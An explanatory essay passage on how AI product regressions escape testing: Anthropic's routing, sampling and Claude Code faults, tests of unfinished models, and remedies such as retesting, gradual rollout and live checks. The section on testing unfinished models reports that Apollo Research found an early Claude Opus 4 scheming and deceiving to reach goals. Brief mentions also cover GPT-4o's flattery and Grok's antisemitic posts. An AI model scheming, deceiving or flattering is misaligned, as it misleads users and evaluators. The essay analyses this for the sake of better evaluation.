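The first fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for a version that could read much longer texts. From 5 August it affected about 0.8% of requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic shared work among servers increased that share, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misdirected. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users could get several poor answers in a row while others noticed nothing. On Amazon's cloud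 service, the fault affected only 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests at its peak.

The second fault was a wrong setting on some servers. It occasionally gave a high probability to words that should have been very unlikely, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in the middle of English answers.

The third fault affected how the software picked each word from those the model rated most likely. Anthropic used a fast, approximate method to find these words, and it sometimes dropped the most likely one. A workaround from December 2024 for a related bug had happened to mask the problem. In late August engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying cause. The fault then appeared intermittently, depending on which calculations ran before it, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

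Anthropic says its evaluations didn't capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The problem would also have been hard to see in an average score. If, for example, a misdirected request is 20 percentage points less likely to get a correct answer, misdirecting 0.8% of requests lowers the average by 0.16 points. That is well within the margin of error of a 1,000-question test, which is about 2.5 points when the score is about 80%. In the hour when 16% of requests were misdirected, the average would have fallen by 3.2 points, but only a test run through the public servers during that hour would have shown it.

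Users noticed the faults, but their complaints were confusing because each fault had different symptoms on different platforms. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with that day's routine change. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not sent in as feedback. In its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that helped it identify and isolate the bugs. It corrected the routing on 4 September, a month after that fault began.

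Anthropic responded by making its evaluations more sensitive and running them continuously on the systems that serve the public. The programmer Mike Hearn, quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), thought this missed something simpler, because he saw no sign of unit tests, the small automatic checks that programmers write for individual pieces of code. He has a good case for the third fault, since a program could repeatedly compare the approximate list of most likely words with an exact one, without anyone judging the quality of an answer. But the fault appeared only under certain conditions, which the check would have had to reproduce.

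### Weeks of testing for a change to Claude Code

Claude Code got worse again in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes.

| Change | Live | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter reasoning by default | 4 March to 7 April | Faster answers that users found less intelligent |
| Deleting old reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour | 26 March to 10 April | A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive |
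| A prompt instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Worse coding |

The third change is the best evidence here against just testing for longer. The instruction told Claude to keep its final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more, and its text between tool uses to 25 words. Anthropic tested it internally for several weeks and saw no drop in scores on the evaluations it ran. After users complained, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction immediately.

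The deletion bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and the staff's own use of the product. It appeared only when someone returned to a session after more than an hour away. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug hard to reproduce, and one of them suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause. When it later had two of its models review the faulty code along with the related code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not. That is promising, but the engineers already knew which change the models should review.

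Before Anthropic made the first change, its tests had shown that answers would be slightly less capable but waits would be much shorter. It thought most people would accept that, but many didn't. More evaluations of coding ability could hardly have predicted this, because they don't measure what users prefer.

None of the three changes affected the API, so an outside evaluator who tested the same models through it that spring would have found nothing wrong, while people using Claude Code were getting worse results.

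Users again supplied much of the evidence. InfoQ (2026) describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo of 6,852 Claude Code session files, which found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. Anthropic's account does not confirm all of her claims, but it describes similar symptoms. The company began looking into complaints in early March and at first struggled to tell them from the usual variation in feedback. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's slow response tested the loyalty of the developers on whom much of its success depends.

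### Tests of unfinished models

A model can also change between an outside test and the release. In late 2024 the American and British governments' AI safety institutes tested an early version of OpenAI's o1. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) report that this version lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public one and had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. After a first round of tests, the institutes adjusted their software to work around the tool and formatting problems and ran the full set again. They still warned that a version better suited to using tools might do better on many of the tests, and they made no claims about any other version of o1.

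METR likewise tested earlier checkpoints of o1 and, according to the system card quoted by miclchen, of GPT-4.5.

Differences between the tested and released versions can skew results in either direction. A test version with fewer safeguards may give more harmful answers than the released one, while a test version that makes mistakes when using tools may seem less capable. US AISI and UK AISI thought that a longer testing period, more resources and monitoring of the released model would allow clearer conclusions. More time with the early version would have improved their estimate of what it could do, but they would still have needed the final version to learn what had changed.

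An advantage of testing an unfinished model is that the developer can still change it. The clearest case is in Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. Apollo Research tested an early version and advised against releasing that version, or even using it inside the company, because it schemed and deceived so often when deception helped it reach a goal. Anthropic attributed much of this to a fault it was already working on, which made early versions far too willing to follow harmful instructions in a system prompt. It continued training and reported that the problem was much reduced in the released model.

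If Apollo had waited for the final version, Anthropic could only have delayed the launch or ignored the problem. But Apollo's findings no longer described the product after the extra training, and the public had to rely largely on Anthropic's own tests for evidence that the fix had worked. Testing both versions gives the developer time to act and lets outsiders check the result. The second test can be short if it repeats the scenarios that went wrong, but it also needs a few new ones in case the model has learned to handle only the old ones.

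### Retesting, gradual rollout and live checks

Longer testing before the first release would not have caught the changes to Grok's prompt or the faults in Claude's software, because none of them existed yet. Developers need to keep checking the product for as long as they keep changing it.

Retesting after each change is the most direct remedy. Anthropic now promises to run a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt. Retesting takes computing power, and staff have to investigate false alarms. If a developer runs 40 evaluations after every change and investigates any drop that chance would produce one time in 20, a harmless change will cause two false alarms on average. Small drops are also hard to detect. If a coding agent solves about half its tasks, comparing two versions on 500 tasks each has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points,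 so a real 3-point drop could easily be mistaken for noise.

Retesting can also delay repairs. OpenAI first responded to GPT-4o's flattery by changing the model's prompt late on a Sunday, and a compulsory week of tests would have delayed that change. A sensible rule might let engineers restore an earlier, tested version immediately but require at least a few quick checks for anything new.

A gradual rollout releases a single change in stages. If only 1% of Grok's replies had used the July update, far fewer people would have seen the antisemitic posts, and somebody would very probably still have reported them. Gradual rollouts work less well for subtle faults. Anthropic's routing error was in effect an accidental rollout to 0.8% of requests, and it continued for more than three weeks before the share grew. A small first group produces fewer complaints, so the developer has to compare that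 group with everyone else and wait long enough to see a difference. Anthropic plans such waiting periods, which it calls soak periods, for changes that might make Claude less capable, although they delay improvements for most people.

Live checks can find faults that exist only in the public system. A developer can send its own test questions through the same route as customers' requests, to every kind of server, all day. This uses computing power but doesn't require anyone to read private conversations. However, these checks find only faults that the questions cover. A routine check would have missed the deletion bug unless it left a session idle for an hour and then continued it. Searching real conversations would cover more situations but intrude more on privacy.

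Developers could also learn more from the complaints they already receive. In 2025 Anthropic had no clear way to connect users' reports with recent changes to its systems. If each report recorded the server, prompt version and settings behind the answer, engineers could sort complaints by those details. If, for example, one group of servers handled 16% of requests but accounted for 60% of complaints, engineers would know where to look first, even if every user described the problem differently.
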